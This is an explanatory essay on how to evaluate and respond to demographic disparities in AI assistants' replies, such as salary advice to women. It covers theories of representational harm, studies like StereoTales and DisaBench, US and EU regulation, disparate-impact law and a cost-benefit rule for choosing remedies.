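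The philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts separates what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. A judge who says "guilty" convicts the defendant, and the defendant's despair is an effect. Emily Corvi and colleagues apply this distinction in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that a system's output can perform, and define representational harms as the real-world effects of such acts. An evaluator can then look for the acts in a model's replies and study their effects separately. A high count of stereotyping replies would indicate a risk of harm but would not show how much harm occurred.

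Jennifer Chien and David Danks, in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), object that existing definitions of representational harm concentrate on behaviour, and they want to include changes in what people believe and feel. If women who use the assistant come to think that their work is worth less, that is a harm even if none of them asks for a lower salary. Text analysis alone couldn't detect it, so an evaluator would have to study people, for example by measuring what women expect to earn before and after several weeks of using the assistant. These effects may also be small for each person and hard to separate from those of everything else they read.

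The two positions can be combined, because a change in someone's beliefs is one possible effect of a speech act. But evaluators have more reason to sort outputs carefully into types under the first position, and to spend more of the budget studying readers under the second.

On a third view, a disparity can be wrong even if it has no effect on anyone. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning, including the history and status of the person's group, and not on anyone's intention or whether the person feels insulted. On this view, the assistant or its provider may have wronged Maria even though she got her $80,000. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen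 defends the opposite position, that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does to people.

Hellman's view explains why people object to a demeaning remark that its target never hears. It is harder to apply to a disparity that exists only in averages, such as Eloundou and colleagues' finding that stories for users with female names had female main characters slightly more often. No single story with a heroine demeans anyone, so an offending reply would be hard to identify under the speech-act approach. Chien and Danks could instead ask whether reading many such stories changes what children expect of girls and boys. A follower of Hellman would have to decide whether the pattern itself expresses anything about women's worth, and it probably doesn't.

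The dispute affects how many women an evaluator should count as harmed. If only lost pay matters, the 3,000 affected replies may correspond to about 60 women or about 900, on the guesses used earlier, and it is urgent to find out which. If a lower figure wrongs a woman as soon as the assistant gives it to her because of her sex, the relevant number is about 3,000 a month, whatever the women do next. Effects on beliefs could reach more women, since those whose figure was only slightly lower might also absorb the message, or these effects could be negligible. An evaluator can report these estimates separately and say which view of harm each one assumes, since adding them together would count the same women more than once.

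## Who should make the judgement

Someone has to make the final decision when members of a provider's fairness team accept all of these estimates but disagree about whether to change the model. Two members might disagree because one counts only lost pay as harm and the other counts every unequal answer.

| Possible judge | Information | Power | What may distort the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training methods, private conversations | Can change the model for everyone | Pays for any repair and suffers from bad publicity |
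| Deployer | The actual use and the local rules | Can change instructions, add human review or switch models | Wants the product to look safe and cheap to run |
| Users | What they wanted and what they did with the answer | Can complain or leave | See only their own answers |
| Affected groups | What a harm is like and what a phrase means to them | Little, unless someone gives them a vote | Members disagree, and spokespeople may not be typical |
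| Outside auditors | How several models compare | Can publish findings | Often need access or fees from the company they examine |
| Language-model graders | Patterns in training text | Can label millions of answers, but only advise | May share the blind spots of the model they grade |
| Regulators | Company records, if they demand them | Can investigate and penalise | Priorities change with governments |
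| Courts | Evidence from both sides | Can order compensation and changes | Hear only the cases that people bring, often years later |

The provider has the most information about the model and the most direct power to change it, but it also pays for any repair, which could bias its judgement. Women who have negotiated a rise may know better than the provider's engineers how much a low opening salary request can cost, but they can't change the model.

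### What providers and deployers owe

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that regulators can prescribe what companies have to find out and disclose about a general-purpose model, but not fair outcomes, such as meeting the four-fifths rule, because the model has no single context.

On this view, a provider should study how its training decisions affect fairness later, or disclose enough for outsiders to do so. It should also disclose who uses its model and for what. Otherwise, if a recruitment firm's AI negotiation coach gives women lower salary figures, the firm can blame the model and the provider can blame the firm's instructions. Disclosure would also help auditors notice when the same model has put someone at a disadvantage with an employer, a landlord and a lender.

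Deployers are closer to the people affected. They should disclose what people use the system for, how it personalises answers and which social groups its users belong to. Data on social groups is risky, because noncitizens or queer users may be in danger if a company records who they are. Raman and colleagues would therefore let companies share such data only with auditors and public agencies. Deployers should also test the system before and after launch, on real and artificial data, and involve outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

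The case for prescribing a process is that a correction for one use can ruin another. Raman and colleagues cite old property deeds with clauses that barred people of certain races from owning a home. A model that can't produce racist language may be useless for finding those clauses, and a provider that removes this ability has made the decision for every deployer. Raman and colleagues still expect providers to fix egregious problems, but consider most of a provider's other duties indirect.

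This division helps less with Maria's assistant, because the company that trains a consumer chatbot usually also runs it. Raman and colleagues limit their argument about indirect duties to providers that aren't deployers. A company that is both provider and deployer can't claim not to know the context, because it holds the conversations.

A more general objection is that a company can disclose a disparity and then do nothing about it. Raman and colleagues concede that gathering information "is no guarantee of accountability", but argue that it can still change behaviour, since published audits have led to the suspension of some predictive policing systems and to changes in other products. They also argue that nobody can choose a sensible remedy without this information. They want the law to require disclosure because market pressure alone is too weak.

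New York City's experience supports the objection. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell how many had broken it. A stronger law could require a company to say, by a fixed date, what it will do about a disparity and why, without dictating what it decides.

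### What a British panel called harmful

Researchers can separate finding a pattern from judging it. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model made up everything else, and three language models then extracted the character's other traits from the story.

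The researchers, most of whom work for the AI-testing company Giskard, kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. For an imposed trait a and another trait b, the lift is

lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

The study found a lift of 2.9 for this pair, which is what you would get if 10% of all characters but 29% of non-binary characters worked in the arts.

The procedure produced 1,580 associations but did not judge whether they were harmful, so the researchers recruited 247 people in Britain to do so. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The researchers classified an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and about 15% of the associations met that threshold. These included the link between high income and being Jewish, which appeared in the stories of 10 models, but not the link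 between old age and retirement. Every model produced at least 20 harmful associations.

The raters also had to say whether each pattern was common in real life, because a stereotype can be both realistic and harmful. People with low incomes tend to have less education, for example, but the panel still judged it harmful for models to keep portraying them that way. An engineer who defined bias as inaccuracy might not have intervened.

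A bare majority of raters can be enough to label a link harmful, although Le Jeune and colleagues call their threshold conservative. In their online results, the link between low income and insecure work counts as harmful with an average rating of only 3.0. Seven raters who gave four 4s, two 2s and a 1 would produce that average and a median of 4. If one of those 4s were a 3, the label would change.

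The same 23 models then rated the associations. On average, a model agreed with the panel 77% of the time about whether an association was harmful. Only about 15% of the associations were harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmless" would have agreed about 85% of the time. No model clearly beat that rate. Still, the models' average ratings put the associations in a roughly similar order to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.64.

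Models rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as 0.12 points more harmful. These differences are small, but the pattern was similar across providers. A company that let a model set its priorities would probably give too little weight to class, by the panel's standards. Education, employment and income were also among the traits with the most harmful associations in the models' own stories, so models are least reliable as judges of the traits that need the most attention. OpenAI's grader also agreed with people much more closely for some group comparisons than for others.

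Le Jeune and colleagues used a panel that was 90% White and entirely British to judge associations from stories in languages such as Hindi and Arabic. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages. The researchers chose a uniform panel because people from opposing cultures would have given polarised ratings. This made the results steadier but removed disagreement that a provider with users worldwide has to face. They regard their counts as lower bounds, since British raters may miss stereotypes that hurt people elsewhere. A panel from another country might also consider some of the "harmful" associations harmless, and it could rate the same list without anyone generating new stories.

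### When disabled people judge answers about disability

The British raters judged stereotypes about many groups they didn't belong to. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) instead gave disabled people a central role. The Microsoft researchers held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and developed a list of 12 kinds of harm. Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognise as a harm.

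The team then put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two to each answer, without knowing which model had written it. Some of the harmful answers were polite and apparently helpful. One advised a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave someone who was afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside.

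Standard filters missed nearly all of the answers that annotators had called harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of them and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%, and both caught only stereotyping. These tools are designed to detect abuse, not pity or dangerous cooking advice, so a provider can't treat the absence of flags as evidence that disabled users are safe. A language-model grader with detailed instructions might do better, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

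The annotators also often disagreed with each other, giving different verdicts on 143 answers (27%). Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31, on a scale where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.09 for pity. Agreement was highest on physical danger and stereotyping. When the annotators rated the prompts, each gave the highest harm scores to categories close to their own disability.

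A fifth person, who had experience provoking model failures but no experience of disability, settled the disputes. Readers can calculate from the published figures what other rules would have produced.

| Rule for calling an answer harmful | Harmful answers out of 525 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must agree | 67 | 13% |
| The fifth person settles disputes | 124 | 24% |
| One annotator is enough | 210 | 40% |

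The answers are the same in every row, so changing only the rule for handling disagreement can triple the harm rate. A provider that wanted a low rate could get one by requiring unanimity. Providers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results, and publish the share of disputed answers.

Kim and colleagues report that the fifth person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own disability matched the category, and take this as evidence that lived experience matters. The evidence is fairly weak. One of the two annotators in every dispute had called the answer harmful, so the annotators' overall rate was 50%, and the fifth person's rate of 40% is not far below that.

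The four annotators can't represent all disabled people. They include all the authors, none of whom is Deaf or hard of hearing. Norms also differ between places. "Handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English, so a judgement made in one language may be wrong in another. The authors acknowledge that working for a company that develops AI might lead them to favour harms it can easily fix. Phi-4 had the lowest harm rate of the three models, 16% against 32% for Llama. Hiding the models' names makes favouritism unlikely, but judgements from a group with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

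### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may start judging some corrections of bias. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 7 July, applies the ban on deception to companies that market AI.

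The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports the FTC's view that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to do what users ask as accurately as they can. A company that secretly trains a model towards another goal may therefore deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary errors don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC supports its argument by claiming that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without independently checking them.

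How this would apply to Maria depends on what she asked. If she wanted to know what women in her job earn and the provider had secretly trained the model to inflate the number, the FTC's theory would fit well. But if she wanted the highest figure her employer might accept, giving her the lower figure instead of Mark's would depart from her goal, so the FTC's test could support the correction. A cautious provider might still decide that leaving the disparity alone is legally safer, because the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, not flaws a model picks up from its data.

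Critics reject the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center calls it false in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Beaudet, writing for the industry group The Digital Chamber, gives the example of face recognition, which needs extra training to work equally well on Black and white faces. That correction makes the system more accurate. Other corrections involve a trade-off. When groups have different base rates, for example, a system can't give them both equal error rates and equally reliable warnings. A regulator that demands accuracy therefore has to say which kind it means, and Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that the FTC hasn't clearly defined accuracy or other key terms.

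They also expect companies to argue that choosing a model's outputs is protected speech. The FTC would probably answer that it targets only misleading commercial claims. In their comment *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urge the agency to withdraw the proposal. Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC at least that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

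The comment period ended on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. In a final version, the FTC would tell companies how it interprets the law, but if it sued, a court would still have to decide whether a particular correction had deceived anyone.

### Who judges employment decisions in the United States

Federal agencies are also withdrawing from disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral-looking practices, as *Griggs* did. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give such cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The planned withdrawal of the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule is part of the same change.

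Agencies can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers themselves can still sue employers. Courts may also hold a tool's maker liable. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with his suit against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence that no auditor could obtain. But someone first has to suspect discrimination, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how a model scored other applicants.

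Some states give people rights against automated decisions. Colorado went furthest in 2024, with a law that would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

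Colorado's new AI law no longer contains the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) notes that it also drops mandatory risk programmes and yearly impact assessments. The law instead provides the right to an explanation after a bad outcome, the right to correct data and the right to meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the rules take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays them.

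This moves much of the judgement from the company's risk assessors to the person affected and a human reviewer. CFO Dive reports that the law covers decisions about hiring and pay. It could apply if Maria's employer used an assistant to set her salary, but not when she asks one for advice at home. Individual review is good at catching a wrong fact in someone's file but bad at catching a disparity, which shows only across many decisions.

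Since January 2026, Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions, whether or not the employer intended it.

State and federal rules may conflict. The FTC (2026) says Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' outputs, and argues that federal law overrides such laws where the two conflict. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC also objects to the revised version of Colorado's law, because it might make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. They expect states to reply that a company can follow anti-discrimination rules and tell users that it does so. Until a court decides, one authority could penalise a provider for a disparity, and another could penalise it for correcting the disparity without telling users.

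### The EU's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act relies more on preparation before a system reaches people. AI systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and other decisions about working conditions are classed as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Raman and colleagues note that an early draft required the data to be complete and free of errors, while the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

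Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring system checks whether the system meets these requirements, without an outside assessor. The company therefore makes the judgement before launch, although public authorities can investigate later and demand its documents. Under Article 25, a recruitment firm that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to make that judgement even though another company trained the model.

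These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for hiring systems. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, so courts and national equality bodies can act, but without the records the new duties will create.

### Should the provider decide?

There is a good case for leaving the judgement to the provider. OpenAI could study how names affect ChatGPT's answers only because it had access to private conversations. Providers can also act quickly. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launch, whereas the EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems will take effect more than three years after the Act became law. Governments also have interests of their own, and an agency may demand a correction under one administration that the next administration calls deceptive. If a provider judges wrongly, its users can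 at least switch to a competitor.

The last point is the weakest. Maria can't switch providers over a disparity she can't see, and switching might not help her, because a quarter of the harmful associations in StereoTales appeared in at least half of the models. A provider also decides what to test, how large a gap has to be before it matters and whether to publish the result. When it calls a gap acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether it means that the gap is harmless or that it is expensive to fix. Even if they meant well, a few hundred employees would be setting norms for users in countries they have never visited.

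The arguments for letting the provider judge are mostly about finding and repairing disparities, while the arguments against are mostly about deciding which disparities are acceptable. It therefore makes sense to separate these tasks.

### Ways to divide the decision

People from the affected group could rate the harm. For pay advice, a panel might include women from several occupations who have recently negotiated their salaries. Some might prefer a lower opening figure because they fear employers will react badly, so the evaluator should ask separately whether the advice would help them and whether it is fair to give it only to women. The first question is partly factual, and evidence about how employers react could answer it better than a vote. An outside organisation should choose the panel, since a provider could pick people likely to approve.

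Deployers could describe how the model is used, since they know whether the figure goes to an employee or a manager and whether anyone checks it first. But a deployer gains from describing its product as low-risk, so an auditor should compare the description with a sample of real requests.

An independent body could hear disputes. In 2020, Meta set up an Oversight Board that can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, although the board's wider policy recommendations aren't binding. The board also depends on money from Meta and hears very few of the cases that people submit. A similar board for AI models couldn't rely on complaints from individual users, who rarely notice a disparity. It would also have to accept cases from auditors and advocacy groups, and would need access to the provider's data.

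Each arrangement lacks something that another supplies. A panel knows about the harm but can't enforce its verdict, and a board with binding powers would be too slow to examine every disparity. In the case of Maria's advice, the provider could measure the gap and propose a repair, and the panel could rate the harm. If the panel found the gap harmful and the provider refused to act, the provider would have to publish its reasons, and the board would decide.

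A small recruitment firm couldn't afford all of this. Raman and colleagues suggest scaling a company's duties to its resources and to the severity of the harm, how many people it reaches, who bears it and whether they can avoid the system. The firm could reuse the provider's panel results if its coach gave the same kind of advice to similar people. If it used the model to reject applicants, it would need a new assessment. The applicants never agreed to a private board's authority, so they would also need a regulator or court that could overrule the board.

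## Weighing the evidence and choosing an intervention

Even if a provider, a panel and a board have divided the judgement about Maria's advice among themselves, they still need to agree on what to do for each possible answer. Otherwise they could spend months debating a gap that a larger test would have ruled out, or keep testing one that everybody already considers harmful. The table sets out a procedure that works before and after a launch.

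| Question | Evidence | Who answers | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the disparity real? | Tests with many names and wordings, and an interval for the gap | Provider or outside auditor | Ask whether the purpose justifies it | Record the result and stop | Test more requests |
| Does the purpose justify it? | What users want, the comparison standard, facts about the groups | Deployer describes the use, panel judges | Keep the difference and explain it where useful | Estimate the harm | Estimate the harm and record the disagreement |
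| Is the harm large enough to matter? | Number of replies, what users do with them, whether they can recover a loss | Provider supplies numbers, panel rates severity | Look for a remedy | Record it and retest when the model changes | Survey users or run an experiment |
| Is a remedy worth its cost? | Tests of each remedy on the affected requests and on others | Provider proposes, board settles disputes | Apply the best one | Publish the reasons and warn users | Try it on a small share of requests |
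| Did the remedy work? | The original test, repeated on new requests | Outside auditor | Keep it | Try another | Extend the trial |

In Maria's case, the hypothetical test of 10,000 requests makes it very likely that the gap is real. The purpose of her request doesn't seem to justify the gap, although someone who expects employers to punish women for asking for a lot might disagree. The size of the harm is unclear, because the estimates ranged from 26 to 1,410 women losing pay for each month of requests. The provider should survey its users, and meanwhile it can look for a remedy cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the harm turns out to be fairly small.

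Every "unclear" finding needs a deadline, because a company that doesn't want to act can always commission another test. When the deadline passes, the evaluator should continue with the best available estimate and state how uncertain it is.

### A fast route for severe harm

A provider should restrict the affected replies immediately, without completing all five stages, if a credible report describes severe harm that is hard to reverse and the restriction is narrow and easy to lift. For example, DisaBench describes a reply that advised a blind person to touch a hot pan. One reply can't show that blind users get worse cooking advice than sighted users, but the provider doesn't need to establish that before blocking advice to touch hot cookware.

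The evaluators can then go through the normal stages while the block is in place. The block should expire after, say, two weeks unless the evidence supports keeping it. Without an expiry date, people may forget about a hasty block, and a badly designed one could leave blind users without any cooking advice.

### The three steps of disparate-impact law

US courts follow a similar sequence. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, a worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", statutory language quoted in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The brief concerned *Lanning v. SEPTA*, a case about a test that required applicants to Philadelphia's transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Far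 fewer women than men could do this.

Even if the employer proves necessity, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. For the transit police, someone might have proposed training applicants before the test. *Less Discriminatory Alternatives* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes a similar shifting of the burden of proof in lending cases.

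The legal steps match the procedure's questions about whether a disparity is real, whether the purpose justifies it and whether there is a better option. The law has no separate step for the size of the harm, since losing a job or a loan is plainly serious. The procedure needs such a step because an assistant's replies range from trivial to life-changing.

The federal government is trying to narrow the legal test. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department would require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Workers would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective. Epstein Becker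 Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC.

The consumer-finance regulator CFPB went further in April 2026, issuing a rule under which the main federal law on credit discrimination doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Banks and colleagues (2026) want to strengthen the doctrine instead, because AI can reproduce racial disparities without anyone intending it.

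### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose two hiring models each classify 850 of 1,000 applicants correctly. One might select women at 75% of the men's rate and the other at 92%, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

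In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black and colleagues (2024) argue that because of multiplicity, an equally good model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They therefore want the law to require companies to search. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) supports this by noting that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one that did less harm.

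The current system leaves most of the search for less discriminatory alternatives to the people who sue. King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, conclude that this has not led employers to adopt such alternatives. Employers who want to search on their own also hesitate, because the law forbids reverse discrimination and a change made to help one group could lead to a claim from another.

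It is hard to specify how long a company should search and what counts as an equally good model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that no purely quantitative definition works and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. Chance also complicates the search, because if a developer trains 50 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, some of that model's advantage will be luck and will disappear with new applicants. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on data not used to choose it.

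A provider can apply the same idea to Maria's assistant without training a new model. Ten versions of the assistant's instructions might produce equally useful pay advice but different gaps between women and men.

### Equal outcomes and equal accuracy

Someone comparing alternatives also has to decide which disparity to reduce. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) criticize regulators and courts for looking almost entirely at outcomes, such as approval rates. They want the law to count validity disparities too, meaning differences between groups in how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people.

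Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A but only 40 of 100 in group B, whose credit files contain less information. Of the 40 approved in group B, 36 will repay their loans, but so would 24 of the 60 the lender rejected. The lender could equalise the approval rates by approving another 20 people in group B at random, but on average only 8 of them would repay. The other 12 would have loans they couldn't repay, and 16 reliable borrowers would still have none.

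Better data on group B could help the lender find the reliable borrowers it had missed. The lender could also learn that some of the people it used to approve were likely to default, which would make the model more accurate but widen the approval gap. Caro and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators weigh both kinds of disparity when comparing alternatives, and they use a simulated lender to show how.

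Their point also applies to pay advice. A provider could close the average gap by adding a random amount to the figures it gives women. This would satisfy an evaluator who looked only at averages, but each woman's figure would become a worse guide to what her employer might pay.

### Where the comparison with assistants fails

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and anyone with access can reproduce its outputs. It is also a single practice that a worker can identify, unlike a manager's mixture of habits and impressions.

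This fits a model that scores job applicants, but not Maria's assistant, which doesn't select anyone and whose replies vary. Those replies depend on the model, the deployer's instructions, the stored memory and Maria's wording, so it may be impossible to attribute the gap to any one of these.

The necessity step also works differently. An employer justifies a test by what the job requires, but pay advice has to be justified by Maria's purpose in asking for it. A provider might have a business reason for giving everyone short, cautious answers, but that wouldn't justify giving her a lower figure than Mark.

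The greatest difference is in the search for an alternative. An employer that replaces its hiring model changes how it hires, but a provider that retrains an assistant may also change how the assistant writes code or answers medical questions. An alternative that looks better for pay advice could therefore be worse overall. However, a provider doesn't have to limit itself to equally effective alternatives. It can accept one that makes the assistant slightly less useful if it removes a lot of harm.

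### How sure an evaluator needs to be

How much certainty an evaluator needs before acting depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) work this out for a regulator deciding which employers to investigate for discrimination.

Kline and Walters reanalysed Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious job applications and two later experiments. One of the later experiments covered 2,305 job listings, most of which received four applications with a mix of distinctively Black and distinctively white names. If an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the pattern looks suspicious but could be due to chance. Kline and Walters used the results from all the employers to estimate how common discrimination was, and combined this estimate with each employer's own record.

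In their main model, employers discriminated against Black applicants in about 17% of the jobs, and an employer with the suspicious record had a 62% probability of discriminating. That probability was 85% or more in a less restrictive analysis of the same data. Even a carefully calculated probability can depend heavily on its assumptions.

The regulator investigates when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of an investigation. Kline and Walters mostly assume a cost that justifies investigating an employer when discrimination is at least 80% likely. If the regulator sent ten applications to each job and followed this rule, it would catch about 7.5% of the discriminating employers and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, it would investigate about 13 of the 170 who discriminate and fewer than two of the 830 who don't. Keeping false accusations this rare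 means missing more than 150 discriminating employers.

A conventional significance test can be a poor substitute for this calculation. With four applications per job, testing at the 1% level would lead the regulator to investigate employers with only a 33% chance of discriminating, and most of its investigations would be mistaken. Employers who don't discriminate outnumber those who do by almost five to one, so even a low error rate produces many false accusations.

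Someone evaluating an assistant can use both ideas. If they test 66 tasks and find almost no gaps, a borderline result in one task is more likely to be a false alarm than if half of the tasks had clear gaps. And because changing an assistant's instructions is much cheaper and less damaging than accusing an employer, a provider doesn't need to be 80% sure before changing them.

### A rule for intervening

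A provider should consider an intervention worthwhile when

q × r × H > C

Here q is the probability that the disparity is both real and unjustified, H is the harm it does if so, and r is the share of that harm the intervention would remove. C is the intervention's total downside, including its expense and the damage to other users' answers. Dividing both sides by r × H gives how certain the evaluator needs to be: q > C / (r × H).

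The values in this example are illustrative. Let H be 3,000 units a month, one for each of the estimated 3,000 affected replies. Let q be 0.8, mainly because of doubt about whether the lower figure could be justified. New instructions that remove half of the harm and have drawbacks of 500 units a month would prevent an expected 0.8 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,200 units of harm. They pass because 1,200 is more than 500, and they would pass for any q above one third.

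Refusing all requests for pay advice would remove the whole harm, but this would prevent only 0.8 × 1 × 3,000 = 2,400 units of harm. If the refusals themselves caused 50,000 units of harm, they would do more harm than good even if the disparity were certainly unjustified. A figure that large is plausible because women alone make 375,000 requests a month, and a loss of 0.13 of a unit per request would total nearly 50,000 units.

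The next table adds retraining, which removes 90% of the harm and costs 24,000 units, or 2,000 a month over a year. Each cell gives the expected saving.

| | New instructions (C = 500) | Retraining (C = 2,000) | Refusing all requests (C = 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, H = 3,000 | 1,200, passes | 2,160, passes | 2,400, fails |
| q = 0.3, H = 3,000 | 450, fails | 810, fails | 900, fails |
| q = 0.3, H = 30,000 | 4,500, passes | 8,100, passes | 9,000, fails |
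| q = 0.8, H = 75,000 | 30,000, passes | 54,000, passes | 60,000, passes |

When q falls to 0.3, no remedy in the table is worthwhile at the original level of harm. If the harm is ten times as severe, the same q justifies new instructions or retraining. The fast route makes sense for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and it could do 40,000 units of harm in two weeks, a block that stops 90% of the harm prevents 7,200 units on average.

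A remedy can pass the test without being the best choice. In the last row, refusing all requests passes, but retraining prevents almost as much harm and costs far less. In the first row, new instructions produce a net gain of 700 units, compared with only 160 for retraining. Doing both would be wasteful, because retraining would then prevent 90% of the remaining 1,500 units of harm, which is worth 1,080 units after multiplying by q, less than retraining costs.

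People may disagree about q because they have different values, in which case more testing won't resolve the disagreement. Before trying to settle it, they should check whether it affects the decision. If one member of the panel puts q at 0.9 and another at 0.4, both should support new instructions, because both numbers are above one third. If the second member instead puts q at 0.2, the board has to decide, and averaging the two numbers would hide the dispute.

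Kline and Walters examined a related problem, in which a regulator doesn't know how common discrimination is and wants to limit the worst possible loss. The regulator's threshold for acting rose only from 80% to 83%. The difference would have been larger with a starting threshold of 40%, so a provider that acts on weaker evidence should check more carefully how its decision depends on the assumptions.

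### Remedies, from a warning to withdrawal

The mildest remedy is to tell users about the problem. The assistant could add to its reply that salary suggestions may reflect existing pay gaps, or give a range with the market rate for the job. This is easy to do and leaves the decision to Maria, but she still has to notice the warning and know what to do about it.

A provider can also stop the model from seeing the group marker, for example by leaving the user's name out of requests about pay. This can remove only the part of the gap that comes from the marker, which was about a third of the gap in the study of GPT-5.2's investment advice.

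New instructions are the easiest way to change the model's behaviour directly, but they often work badly. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each stating a decision for the model to explain. Veldanda compared the explanations for two people who differed only in a trait such as gender, race or religion, using eight measures that included length, tone and the number of separate reasons.

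Veldanda took the two models with the largest gaps and separately tested an instruction to ignore personal characteristics and an instruction to give everyone an equally detailed and respectful explanation. Only six of the 32 comparisons (eight measures, two models and two instructions) showed a significant improvement. Four of those six used a measure of how much the explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. Veldanda acknowledges that the gap on that measure would also shrink if the explanations became equally vague for everyone.

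The other two improvements were small reductions in one model's gap in the number of reasons. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone or complexity. When Qwen3 32B was told to ignore personal characteristics, its average gap in length grew from 74 to 101 words, though this could be chance.

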